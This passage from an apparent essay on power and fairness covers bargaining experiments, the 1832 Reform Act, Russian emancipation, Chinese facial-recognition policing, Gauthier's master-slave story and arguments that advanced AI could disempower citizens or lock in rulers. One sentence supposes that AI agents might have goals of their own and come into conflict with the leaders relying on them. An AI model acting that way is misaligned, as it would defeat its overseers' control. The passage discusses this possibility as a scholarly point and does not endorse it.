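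A suitable experiment could pair a strong player with a weak one for ten rounds, with 100 points to divide in each. Without a deal, the strong player would get 40 points a round and the weak player 10. That leaves a surplus of 50, so splitting the surplus equally would give the weak player 35. The strong player would propose a single division for all ten rounds. If the weak player accepted, they could later give up 2 points in any round to destroy some of the strong player's points.

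The researchers would vary how much damage the weak player could do. Suppose the strong player can offer 15 or 35 points, and so gives up 20 more points a round by making the fairer offer. If each act of sabotage destroys 40 points, the strong player comes out ahead if the fairer offer prevents sabotage in more than half of the rounds. If sabotage destroys only 10 points, the strong player ends up with fewer points even if the fairer offer prevents sabotage in every round. In a third version, sabotage would do no damage, like refusal in the impunity game.

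The researchers would randomly assign each strong player no adviser, an AI adviser that aimed to maximise the player's points in the first round only, or one that aimed to maximise them over all ten rounds. They would record what the adviser recommended, what the strong player then offered, and how much each side earned. They would also ask weak players, before any sabotage, whether they felt they ought to keep the deal. The answers would help to separate legitimacy from fear and from calculation as reasons for keeping it.

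In some games the computer would set the terms at random without telling either player. Otherwise, strong players who offer more might also be more pleasant in other ways, and the experiment could not show whether their offers or their manner had prevented anger. The players would need to be people earning real money, because Forsythe and colleagues could not reproduce their ultimatum results when nobody was paid, and an AI playing the farmer might only imitate what angry farmers do in stories.

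If offers varied with a standard deviation of 12 points, the researchers would need about 90 pairs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect of advice. Three kinds of advice and three levels of damage make nine groups, or about 1,600 people. That is far more than any of the AI experiments described here recruited, but an online study could easily recruit that many.

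If the optimists are right, strong players with the far-sighted adviser should offer more when sabotage did them a lot of damage, and should finish with more points than those without the adviser. When sabotage did no damage, an adviser maximizing only its principal's points should recommend the lowest offer the weak player would accept. An adviser that still recommended 35 would be sacrificing its principal's points for fairness, and a principal who noticed could switch advisers.

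## Reform under threat of revolt in Britain and Russia

A proposer in the bargaining games had to satisfy the responder only once, but rulers who face a possible revolution have to offer terms that people will still trust after the threat has passed. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) argue that a ruling elite shares power when repression is expensive and nobody would believe a smaller promise. English voters in 1831 behaved roughly as this theory predicts. But in Russia, the emancipation of the serfs in 1861, which was meant to prevent revolt, set off a wave of unrest.

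### Repressing, paying or sharing power

Acemoglu and Robinson divide society into a small, rich ruling elite and a much larger group of poorer citizens. The citizens can threaten strikes, riots or revolution. The elite can respond by using force, by making concessions such as money or land, or by giving the citizens the vote.

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which the elite holds 70 and the masses 30. A revolution would destroy 40 and leave 60 to the masses. They will keep the peace only if they get 60 without a revolution, so the elite would have to transfer 30 to them and keep 40. If repression costs 20, the elite does better to repress and keep 50. If repression costs 40, repressing would leave the elite with only 30, so it concedes. The masses are equally poor and angry in both cases, so the elite's choice depends on the cost of repression.

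Greater inequality gives the masses more reason to revolt and the elite more reason to stop them by force. If the elite held 80, they would have to transfer 40 to keep the peace, and they would choose repression if it cost less than that.

### Why a promise may not be enough

The example assumes that the masses can rely on the transfer. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) examines what happens when they can't. A war, a bad harvest or a slump may make revolution possible for a while, but once the threat passes, nothing forces the elite to keep paying. This commitment problem can prevent a bargain that both sides would prefer to a fight.

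Suppose both sides care about their total income over the next ten years, and a revolution is possible only in the first year. A revolution would bring the masses 60 a year, or 600 in all. The elite could match this by promising them 30 a year on top of the 30 they already earn, but the masses know that the elite could safely stop paying in the second year, so they can count only on the first payment. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume a limit on taxes, because the rich will move their wealth out of reach if taxes rise too high. If that limit is 40 a year, the masses can get 70 in the first year and 30 in each of the other nine, or 340 in all, so they will revolt.

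Votes solve the problem because the masses then set the taxes themselves, in good years and bad.

| What happens | Masses' income over ten years | Elite's income over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution | 600 | 0 |
| The elite pays 40 in the first year, then stops | 340 | 660 |
| The elite makes a binding promise of 30 a year | 600 | 400 |
| The masses get the vote and tax the elite 40 a year | 700 | 300 |
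| The elite represses the masses at a total cost of 350 | 300 | 350 |

The elite would rather make the binding promise than repress, and the masses would accept it. But if the elite cannot bind itself, it must choose between repression and granting the vote, and it chooses repression. This leaves the elite 50 poorer and the masses 300 poorer than under the binding promise. Rulers' inability to bind themselves, which Krier points out, is therefore a danger to them as well as to their subjects.

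The problem is smaller if the threat keeps returning. If a revolution were possible in eight years out of ten, the elite would have reason to pay in each of those years. Eight payments of 40 would bring the masses' total to 620, enough to prevent a revolution without extending the vote. A well-organised weak party may therefore get money instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while its old elite kept control. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote.

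By the same reasoning, a weak party whose bargaining power will soon fade should ask for something permanent. For example, a farmer who can embarrass a factory only during this month's planning inquiry would do better to demand a seat on its board than a yearly payment the factory could later cancel.

The paper, to which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction, assumes that an elite cannot take votes back. Elites sometimes can, as in France, where the revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote but new restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Land may be harder to take back than a yearly payment. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter soon afterwards. Both acted partly from fear of communism, and neither became a democracy until decades later.

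A small concession can also make matters worse. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson use another model to suggest that the masses may read such a concession as a sign of weakness and demand more, much as German nationalists could after each Allied retreat in the 1920s. The elite then has to choose between force and full democracy.

### The Reform Act of 1832

In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Dunwich, most of which had fallen into the sea, had about 33 voters and two members of Parliament, while Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no members of their own. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office that November under Earl Grey. Grey told the House of Lords that his principle was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

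Grey's bill survived a House of Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then asked the King to dissolve Parliament, and the election that spring became in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs won a solid majority. The Lords rejected the bill that autumn and gave way only in 1832, after more unrest and a promise from the King to appoint new lords if necessary. The act moved seats from tiny boroughs to growing cities and gave the vote to more men with property. The electorate rose from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent.

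Farm labourers had meanwhile risen across much of southern and eastern England. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831 they burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers and parsons. Some landowners received threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing.

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested whether fear of revolution won votes for reform. They mapped 2,818 of these Swing riots, counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won there in 1831. They controlled for how each constituency voted in 1826, its members' votes on an earlier reform proposal, and features of its economy and voting rules.

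In Aidt and Franck's basic estimate, each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.4 points. The reformers' share actually rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent, so the riots would account for about a third of the increase, although Aidt and Franck put the proportion at about half.

Labourers might have rioted more in places that were already turning towards reform, or in places that were turning against it. Aidt and Franck therefore used how the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. Constituencies with longer travel times from Sevenoaks had fewer riots, for reasons that presumably had little to do with their politics. By this method, each extra riot raised the reformers' share by 2.53 points. That estimate is hard to take literally, because it implies that 9.4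 riots added nearly 24 points and that the reformers would have lost ground without them. Travel time may also reflect other differences between the south-east and the rest of England. When the researchers accounted for each constituency's latitude and longitude, travel time no longer predicted the number of riots well.

Aidt and Franck also used a third method, which gave a result between the other two. They matched constituencies that were alike in other respects and found that the share of reformers elected was about 14 points higher in those with more than one riot nearby than in those with one or none. Because the three estimates differ, the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

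Several checks support the conclusion. Swing riots did not predict how the nearest constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, which they might have done if rioters had gathered in districts that favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no difference to voting in 1831, and neither did local food and labour riots from earlier decades.

Aidt and Franck also tested other explanations for the Whig victory, including religious and anti-slavery campaigns, spending on poor relief and the Tories' loss of seats they had once controlled. Accounting for these did not weaken the estimated effect of the riots. Voters might also have rewarded the Whigs for restoring order, but the evidence is mixed. Whigs did better in counties where courts gave rioters harsh sentences but worse where the government set up special courts to try them.

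### Who gained from reform

The rioters were landless labourers, and the act did not give them the vote. Aidt and Franck think voters feared an alliance between these labourers and discontented people higher up, who might have led a revolution. Giving the respectable middle class the vote would deprive the labourers of these leaders. Soldiers put down the labourers' riots, and the courts hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to the Australian colonies.

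In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, according to a footnote, extending the vote to some citizens has no value as a commitment unless the poor become a majority of voters. The 1832 reform does not quite fit this model, because about 95 per cent of the English population still had no vote afterwards, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. The Swing riots are therefore good evidence that fear can move voters to accept a limited reform, but they do little to show that reform made promises to the poor believable.

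Among members of Parliament, fear also seems to have mattered less than petitions and public meetings. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* analyses the vote that the bill survived by a majority of one. Members were more likely to support the bill if they stood to gain from reform themselves, or if people in their area had petitioned or held meetings for it. Violence had some influence if it happened in towns, but none if it happened in the countryside. Because the vote was so close, any of these influences could have been decisive.

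Investors seem to have been frightened too. Dasgupta and Ziblatt, cited by Aidt and Franck, found that yields on British government bonds rose before the act and fell as soon as it passed. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

The limited reform did not satisfy the people it left out. In the 1830s and 1840s the Chartist movement demanded votes for all men, and Parliament refused. It also rejected much smaller extensions of the vote in the calmer 1850s. In 1867, the year after riots in Hyde Park, Parliament gave the vote to enough workers to make them a majority in every urban constituency. Some historians argue that Benjamin Disraeli, who steered the reform through the Commons, wanted the new voters' support for his Conservative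 Party, but the party lost the next election.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits the 1867 reform better than the 1832 one, because in 1867 workers gained real electoral power and redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, although the First World War also pushed them up.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that elites extended the vote because they came to think it unjust to exclude most people. They point out that educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades, yet countries extended the vote at very different times, usually after unrest. They accept that changing values probably explain why British women got the vote after the First World War. Votes for women did not threaten to redistribute much from rich to poor, so they think values could have more influence. A strong party may therefore be most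 willing to act on a moral reason when it has little to lose.

### The emancipation of the serfs

In 1856, after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to end serfdom from above than wait for it to end from below. His manifesto of February 1861 freed the serfs, the peasants tied to nobles' estates. They got personal freedom at once, but not the land many expected. If the landowner agreed, they could take a quarter of the maximum plot for free. Otherwise they had to buy land through the state in instalments over 49 years, or keep paying or working for the noble who owned it.

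The nobles also drew up most of the charters that set each village's land and payments. Peasants were supposed to approve the charters, but officials soon began to impose them without the peasants' consent. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863.

In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen examined records of 3,775 peasant disturbances between 1851 and 1871. They compared the serfs with peasants on state or royal family land, whom the manifesto did not directly affect. A bad harvest or a change in police reporting would probably affect both groups, so a rise in disturbances among the serfs alone would point to emancipation as the cause.

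In 1861 and 1862, the serfs refused to work, pay or accept the new terms about eight times as often as in the previous decade. The comparison group had no such increase. Officials began reporting on peasants more often in 1858, which might exaggerate the change, but refusals were still 3.7 times as frequent as in 1858 to 1860. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order.

The crisis passed fairly quickly. From 1863 to 1871, refusals among the former serfs were 21 per cent less common than before emancipation, while refusals in the comparison group rose by 81 per cent. But when former serfs did rebel, the disturbances were larger than before and more often involved troops.

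The records are biased, because Soviet historians compiled them to show peasants struggling against their exploiters. The historians may have searched hardest for unrest in the years before the reform, which would make the rise in 1861 look smaller than it was. They wanted to document the struggle of all peasants, so their bias is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

Finkel and colleagues blame the unrest on the way the nobles shaped the reform and on the hopes it had raised. Many peasants trusted the tsar but distrusted the nobles who acted in his name. In Hrodno, in what is now Belarus, about 1,000 peasants doubted that the manifesto was genuine and refused to work for their landlords. Disturbances over the terms were most common where fertile soil made the land worth fighting for and where villagers already organised work together.

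The commitment problem cannot explain this revolt. The charters settled land rights for years, and Finkel and colleagues think peasants fought over them because they would last. A promise the strong party can't break makes good terms more valuable, but it also gives the weak party more reason to resist bad terms before they take effect. The same would apply to an AI-brokered deal that neither side could reopen.

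Finkel and Gehlbach model this history in *The Tocqueville Paradox*. Rulers often have to leave reform to local people who benefit from the old order, as Alexander did with the nobles. In the model, a more ambitious promise leads local officials to deliver more but still raises the chance of rebellion, because citizens compare what they get with what the ruler promised. A peasant whom the tsar had promised a whole field would feel robbed if he got half, though he might have welcomed half if he had expected nothing. Their later book, *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, gives other examples of unrest among the people a reform was supposed to help, including French peasants after the abolition of feudalism.

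### Fewer seats for rebellious peasants

In 1864 Alexander created the zemstvos, elected local assemblies that managed services such as roads and schools. The law fixed how many seats in each district went to rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant villages. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) compared the number of seats peasants received in each district with how often peasants had rebelled there in the previous decade. To isolate the effect of unrest, the study used differences in unrest that came from religious divisions and the history of serfdom.

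Peasants got less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this, whereas a simple theory that rulers share power with whoever frightens them would predict the opposite. Where peasants rebel often, the elite has to keep making concessions, so peasants can rely on getting them even without seats. Where rebellion is rare, peasants have more reason to insist on a permanent share of power while they have the chance.

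However, Castañeda Dower and colleagues also found that later redistribution did not follow the pattern this explanation requires. The model correctly predicted where peasants would get fewer seats, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Officials might simply not have wanted to put rebellious peasants in charge of local affairs.

The seats were a weak guarantee because the tsar kept all his power over the assemblies. In 1890 his successor's government reduced the peasants' share of seats and let provincial governors choose the peasant members from elected candidates.

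### When a concession buys peace

The first example, in which peace cost the elite 30, extends to both countries. For Russia, suppose the ruler announces a transfer of 30 but the landlords who carry it out hand over only half. The masses end up with 45 instead of 60 and revolt, so the elite has given up 15 and still has to pay for repression. For Britain, suppose that the elite can win over the middle class for 10 and that repressing everyone else then costs a quarter as much.

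| What the elite does | Elite keeps if repressing everyone costs 20 | Elite keeps if repressing everyone costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Represses everyone | 50 | 30 |
| Transfers the full 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Promises 30, delivers 15, then represses | 35 | 15 |
| Gives 10 to the middle class and represses the rest | 55 | 50 |

A half-delivered reform is the worst choice in either case. A far-sighted adviser to Alexander would have asked who would carry out the manifesto and what they stood to lose. The adviser might have recommended promising less, or sending officials who did not own the land in question. Either would have been difficult, because the tsar depended on the nobles and had few other people to send.

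The British course is best for the elite in both cases, even though most of the masses get nothing. It works only if the elite can separate potential leaders of a revolt from those who would follow them. An elite that can do this, and has good advice about the distant future, may prefer a narrow deal with a dangerous minority to fair terms for everyone.

The elite offers even the narrow deal only if repression is expensive enough. On these figures, once the cost of repressing everyone falls below about 13, the elite does best by conceding nothing to anyone. Technology that makes it cheaper to watch and arrest people could lower the cost that far, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would then predict no reform, no matter how far ahead the government looked.

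Aidt and Franck mention two other theories in which rulers have a reason to share power that does not depend on fear. In one, by Lizzeri and Persico, an elite extends the vote to more people so that politicians will spend money on public goods instead of favours. In the other, by Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, rulers give people political influence in exchange for tax revenue. Such exchanges could continue even if repression were easy, provided the rulers needed something that citizens would provide only willingly. But a government that could see every payment might collect the taxes without offering anyone a vote.

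## Facial recognition in China and the falling cost of enforcement

Police forces across China bought facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s, often soon after local protests. Where police already had more of the technology, there was less unrest under conditions that usually encouraged it. AI can therefore make it cheaper to keep order, which weakens the main strategic reason for fairness. But the Chinese evidence does not show whether officials conceded less as a result. More advanced AI might also replace many of the people rulers depend on. Some reasons for fairness would remain, but most of them apply only if the strong party wants something it cannot simply take.

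### Protests and purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared unrest in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, with what the local police bought. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports by computer. From almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they picked out 28,023 in which police and other security agencies hired firms that make facial recognition. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

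A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter (roughly 18 more events) bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next (roughly 0.7 more contracts). The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter at the time. The conversion to events and contracts is only approximate, because the averages in the article's summary table imply more than twice as many events as its text reports.

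Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and rose most in the quarter just after it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

### Using the weather to find the cause

Police might buy facial recognition in places where they expect trouble, or a booming local economy might bring both protests and bigger police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest with an accidental cause. Storms and poor visibility affect whether people gather and how quickly police can reach them, but they are unlikely to make police want facial recognition for any other reason.

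The researchers started with 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, thunder and wind speed, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. They also allowed the effect of weather to depend on whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day, since good weather will not start a protest if nobody has a grievance. Including protests elsewhere mattered a great deal because weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest.

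When they used only the unrest that this method predicted, a one standard deviation increase in unrest led to a 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviation increase in facial recognition in the next quarter. However, the procedure divides the data at random, and the median result from 100 random starts was 0.24. The larger figures are therefore probably too high, but the effect does not depend on one particular random start.

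Finding out whether the technology worked was harder, because the police had bought most of it where unrest was likely. The researchers therefore compared prefectures and found that the same weather led to less unrest in those that already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, or by 28 per cent with all the controls included (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 54 per cent). Facial recognition and cameras together reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

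Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals did not have this effect, so local officials' general enthusiasm for technology is a poor explanation. But police purchases were not random. A prefecture that bought facial recognition after a protest may also have arrested the organisers or paid off the people who complained, and the weather method cannot fully separate the effects of these responses.

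Facial recognition reduced unrest mainly by preventing surges. In a quarter with average weather, a one standard deviation increase in the technology reduced unrest by only about 6 per cent of the mean, and even this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for population. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, however, rulers share power because of rare moments when revolution is possible, so a technology that made those moments rarer could remove the reason for reform even if it didn't change the level of unrest in ordinary years.

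### What has changed since 2020

Beraja and colleagues do not think that China owes its stability mainly to AI, at least not yet. Their unrest data depend on news reports, and police who identify organisers early might stop a protest from reaching the news. It is somewhat reassuring that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, and that the number of events was close to the number recorded by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States. But the main comparison leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the security contracts in Xinjiang, the region with some of China's harshest surveillance.

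The study measured protest but not local governments' concessions, and it does not give a cost per protest prevented. It therefore does not show whether China is above or below the threshold at which an elite stops making concessions in the British and Russian example.

The cost of enforcement has probably fallen since the period the data cover. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that widely available language models can now sort texts, map social networks, detect the mood of a message and write code, all of which are parts of working surveillance systems. One such system in China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously looks for behaviour that officials associate with instability. Police sometimes act on its results even when these are uncertain. Another programme, Sharp Eyes, combines street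 cameras, number-plate readers and maps. This is evidence that more of the work can now be automated, but it does not show how much unrest the newer tools prevent.

Police purchases also helped improve the technology. Firms that won a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for shops and other commercial customers. Police demand after a protest can therefore help make later enforcement cheaper.

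### The masters who freed their slaves

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be just. He uses a story about a society of masters and slaves to explain why coercion is a bad basis for an agreement. The story also shows what happens when coercion no longer takes much money or effort.

Suppose this society produces 100. The masters get 70, the slaves get 10, and the remaining 20 goes on guards, chains and whips. A master might notice that this 20 is wasted. If the masters freed the slaves, and the slaves agreed to go on working, the two groups could share the saving equally. Both would be better off, with the masters getting 80 and the former slaves 20.

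The slaves were getting so little only because the masters could beat them, and the masters gave up that power by freeing them. If each group could produce 30 on its own, the former slaves would do better to leave than to work for 20. They might stay for 50, which gives each group its 30 plus half of the 40 they gain by working together.

Gauthier thought that people would willingly comply with a bargain only if neither side had reached its fallback position by taking advantage of the other. In a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he has someone whose produce was seized before a deal was offered answer, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, explains that the starting point matters so much to the theory because fair bargaining passes on any unfairness the parties bring to it.

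Freeing the slaves is therefore a gamble for the masters. Under the table's assumptions, they split the saving equally if the former slaves keep the original terms, but they have only their own 30 if the former slaves leave.

| Cost of coercion | Masters' income with slavery | Masters' income if former slaves keep the terms | Chance of this needed to justify the gamble | Cost to the masters of a 50–50 split |
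|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| 10 | 80 | 85 | 91% | 30 |
| 5 | 85 | 87.5 | 96% | 35 |
| 1 | 89 | 89.5 | 99.2% | 39 |

When coercion costs 20 units, the masters could gain from ending it and might take the risk if they trusted the slaves. If the cost falls to 1, they can gain half a unit at most and would have to trust the slaves almost completely. Only the cost of the guards has changed, so the slaves are no better off than before and resent their position just as much.

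As coercion gets cheaper, the masters also give up more by accepting an equal split. They lose 20 in the first row and 39 in the last, because slavery has become more profitable. Better enforcement therefore hurts the weak party in two ways, since that party has less to offer and must ask for a larger concession.

### Replies to Gauthier

The economist James Buchanan started his theory of the social contract from what each side could take and defend by force. On this view, the former slaves might keep to very unequal terms after all, because they know the masters could enslave them again. They must choose between 20 and a return to 10, because nobody will let them leave with 30. This is a serious objection if the masters have kept their weapons. But the agreement would then rest on fear, which is another kind of enforcement, and the masters could offer 10.5 instead of 20. Easier coercion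 also makes the threat of re-enslavement more believable and reduces the value of being free.

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, separates two claims that Gauthier needs to prove: that it is rational to be trustworthy, and that it is rational to be just, in the sense of giving others a fair share and demanding one for yourself. It may well be rational to be trustworthy, because people who keep their word get more chances to cooperate. But this doesn't show that it is rational to be just, since a trustworthy person could consistently sign and honour unfair contracts.

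To close this gap, Gauthier relied on what he called narrow compliance, a disposition to cooperate only when the terms are roughly fair. If enough people have it, exploiters find no partners. But someone with a fallback of 10 and an offer of 20 loses 10 by refusing. That can be worthwhile if refusals lead to better offers, as they do in the ultimatum game. A party with overwhelming enforcement has no need to improve its offer, so the person who refuses just ends up with less.

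Gauthier himself accepted another limit. In his theory, people have reason to stop taking advantage of others only if they expect to gain by cooperating with them. Someone too weak to offer anything gets no protection, like the creatures Hume imagined. Many readers conclude that Gauthier was describing prudence and calling it morality. But the optimists' reply is also about prudence, so his story of the master and slaves is still useful for judging it. The story suggests that a far-sighted master would keep his slaves if guards were cheap.

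### Rulers who no longer need their people

The masters in the story still depend on slaves to do the work. Several recent writers worry that AI could end even this dependence.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that throughout history, owners of capital have needed workers, and states have needed large populations to be productive and win wars. Capable AI and robots would end both needs. Political and economic elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to pay a basic income to people replaced by machines. Carvalho thinks industrial countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, so he expects support for these protections to weaken as they become less necessary. He compares this with the fate of the samurai, Japan's warrior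 class, who lost their position once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat expert swordsmen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about taxes. Once a state is funded by taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' labour, the paper argues, it "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Such a state is usually compared to the Gulf monarchies, which are funded by oil.

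Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that the comparison with oil states is a bad one. It draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who held that rulers become independent of their citizens when the money comes from abroad and very few people are needed to collect it. The state usually owns the oil, but if private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still need those citizens to pay taxes. They could refuse, or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

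This is a good answer to the claim about taxes, but I doubt that an owners' strike would be as powerful as a workers' strike. Troops cannot easily force angry workers to do their jobs well, whereas they could seize a data centre and run it as well as before, unless the owners can destroy it or lock the new operators out. The owners' threat to stop production therefore depends on their protection against seizure, which overwhelming enforcement removes.

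Goldstein and Salib also argue that voters would not let themselves starve. If one company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, a majority could tax it heavily or take it over and share the proceeds, so on their account extreme concentration makes the rich easy to expropriate. This argument holds only if elections still decide who governs and the police obey the winner. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to become partners of the security services, in which case voters would be trying to expropriate the organisations that enforce the law.

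Both papers say that much depends on who owns the technology. If many people can own cheap systems that do most valuable work, a ruler must still bargain with a large part of the population. If the government owns the only powerful system, the reply about taxes fails because the state can produce its own revenue. Goldstein and Salib's case is strongest for countries that are already democratic when advanced AI arrives, and it offers little reassurance to people in other countries.

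### Willing cooperation

The most promising remaining reason for fairness is that the strong party wants something people do well only if they choose to. For the masters to gain from freeing their slaves, half of what free people produce would have to be worth more than the income from slavery. If coercion costs 20, free people must produce more than 140 where slaves and masters had produced 100. If it costs 1, they must produce more than 178. Freedom may well raise output by 40 per cent in skilled work, but an increase of 78 per cent is much harder to achieve.

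AI might take longer to replace people than Carvalho fears. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if AI systems did every task better than people, some tasks might be left to people because the systems were needed for more valuable work. Suppose an AI system could do a book-keeper's daily work in one hour, but could earn £500 in that hour by designing drugs. Its owner would gain by paying a human book-keeper anything up to £500. But if computing became so plentiful that an hour of it was worth £1, the book-keeper's daily work would be worth only £1 as well. Wages could also collapse if AI systems competed with people for something both need, such as energy or land.

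However, valuable workers can have little bargaining power, as the masters' slaves did. People gain power from work that others cannot check, because then nobody can punish them for doing it badly. Software that records every keystroke, or compares each day's results with a prediction, makes effort easier to check and therefore easier for an employer to demand. Employers could use AI this way before they use it to replace workers.

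Goldstein and Salib argue that knowledge of what people want and can do is also hard to take by force. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they say people often lack this knowledge themselves until they face a real choice at a real price. A planner could not extract it by interrogation, because it does not exist beforehand. A government therefore has reason to leave people free to choose if it wants a rich and varied economy, but much less reason if it wants only missiles and palaces.

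### Splits within the strong side

Goldstein and Salib describe selectorate theory, developed by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which says that leaders spend money on the people who can keep them in office, called the winning coalition. A leader can buy the loyalty of a small coalition with private rewards, but when the coalition is large, public goods such as roads and schools become the cheaper way to please it, and everyone else benefits too.

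A hypothetical ruler can either build a public health service for 60 or pay a private reward of 1 to each member of a coalition. With 80 generals, officials and police chiefs to satisfy, the health service is cheaper. If software takes over most of their work and the ruler needs only five of them, private rewards cost 5, and the public loses its hospitals even though nobody's anger has changed and the police are no more brutal.

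The Chinese police forces that hired fewer officers and put more of them at desks may have taken a small step toward enforcement that depends less on human cooperation. Fewer people must now agree before the state can act, though each skilled analyst may be harder to replace than a patrolman was. The East German government fell while hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and their commanders have to allow for this. A ruler who replaced soldiers with intent-aligned AI systems would lose this long-standing reason for restraint.

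Rulers might still face splits among those they depend on. The people who build, update and hold the passwords to the AI systems could take over the role generals play now. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents might have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders who rely on them. Either group could threaten the ruler. But this would help ordinary people only if one faction needed their support against another, as British politicians needed voters. If the factions can settle their dispute with machines and money, they will bargain with each other and leave everyone else out.

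### Third parties who watch

A strong party that treats one partner badly may lose other partners. When coercion costs 1, the masters gain 39 by refusing an equal split, so outsiders could change the masters' minds by withholding trade worth more than 39 to them. The outsiders would need to see what is happening, care enough to give up their own profits, and act together.

Gauthier's narrow compliance does not guarantee this, because it only requires people to refuse terms that are unfair to them. A foreign merchant whom the masters pay honestly has no self-interested reason to boycott them over the slaves, unless the merchant expects to be the next victim or dislikes slavery for its own sake.

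AI helps with the first requirement, because satellite images, leaked records and automated audits of the kind Krier proposes could make abuse harder to hide. AI does more harm to the other two. A country that can produce almost everything at home loses less in a boycott, and governments that buy surveillance technology from the strong party are unlikely to punish it for using the same technology. Beraja and colleagues counted 176 export deals by Chinese firms that make facial recognition. Firms whose first contract came from the police, after local unrest, were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that had worked for other public bodies in similar places. That is a large difference, given that only about 1 per cent of the firms with such police contracts had exported anything.

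A reputation for fair dealing can still be worth having when several powers have similar strength, but a single power that dominated all the others would not need their good opinion.

### Doubt that dominance will last

A ruler who may one day be weak has a reason to treat the weak well now. Suppose that masters who kept slaves would get only 10 if the slaves ever took power, whereas masters who had already agreed to an equal split would keep their 50. If every unit of income is equally valuable, fairness is the better choice when the chance of an overthrow exceeds 33 per cent if coercion costs 20, or 49 per cent if it costs 1. Masters who valued income logarithmically, as Drexler does, would be more cautious and choose fairness above 17 and 26 per cent respectively.

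Cheaper enforcement therefore means that the powerful need to face a higher risk of losing power before fairness is worthwhile, and it presumably also lowers that risk. A few officials in a shaky regime might still think the risk high enough. But they would also have to believe that their victims would remember the favour, and the victims have a commitment problem too, because they cannot bind themselves today to be merciful once they have power.

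It is much less clear whether AI would make dominance permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could use advanced AI to preserve its values for a very long time, because software can be copied exactly, whereas dictators die and their heirs change their minds. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed, and that the argument takes for granted what most needs explaining, which is how one would arise. They also cite Nick Bostrom's suggestion that new technology could give ordinary people access to terrible weapons, which would give leaders more reason to fear their citizens.

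Cheap weapons are a poor basis for fairness because they would give power to anyone willing to use them, including people with no complaint about injustice, and a government could respond with even more surveillance. Doubt about the future is most useful for encouraging fairness before anyone has won, because each later year of unchallenged rule gives the strong party more reason to think it will never need mercy.

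### The wish to be seen as legitimate

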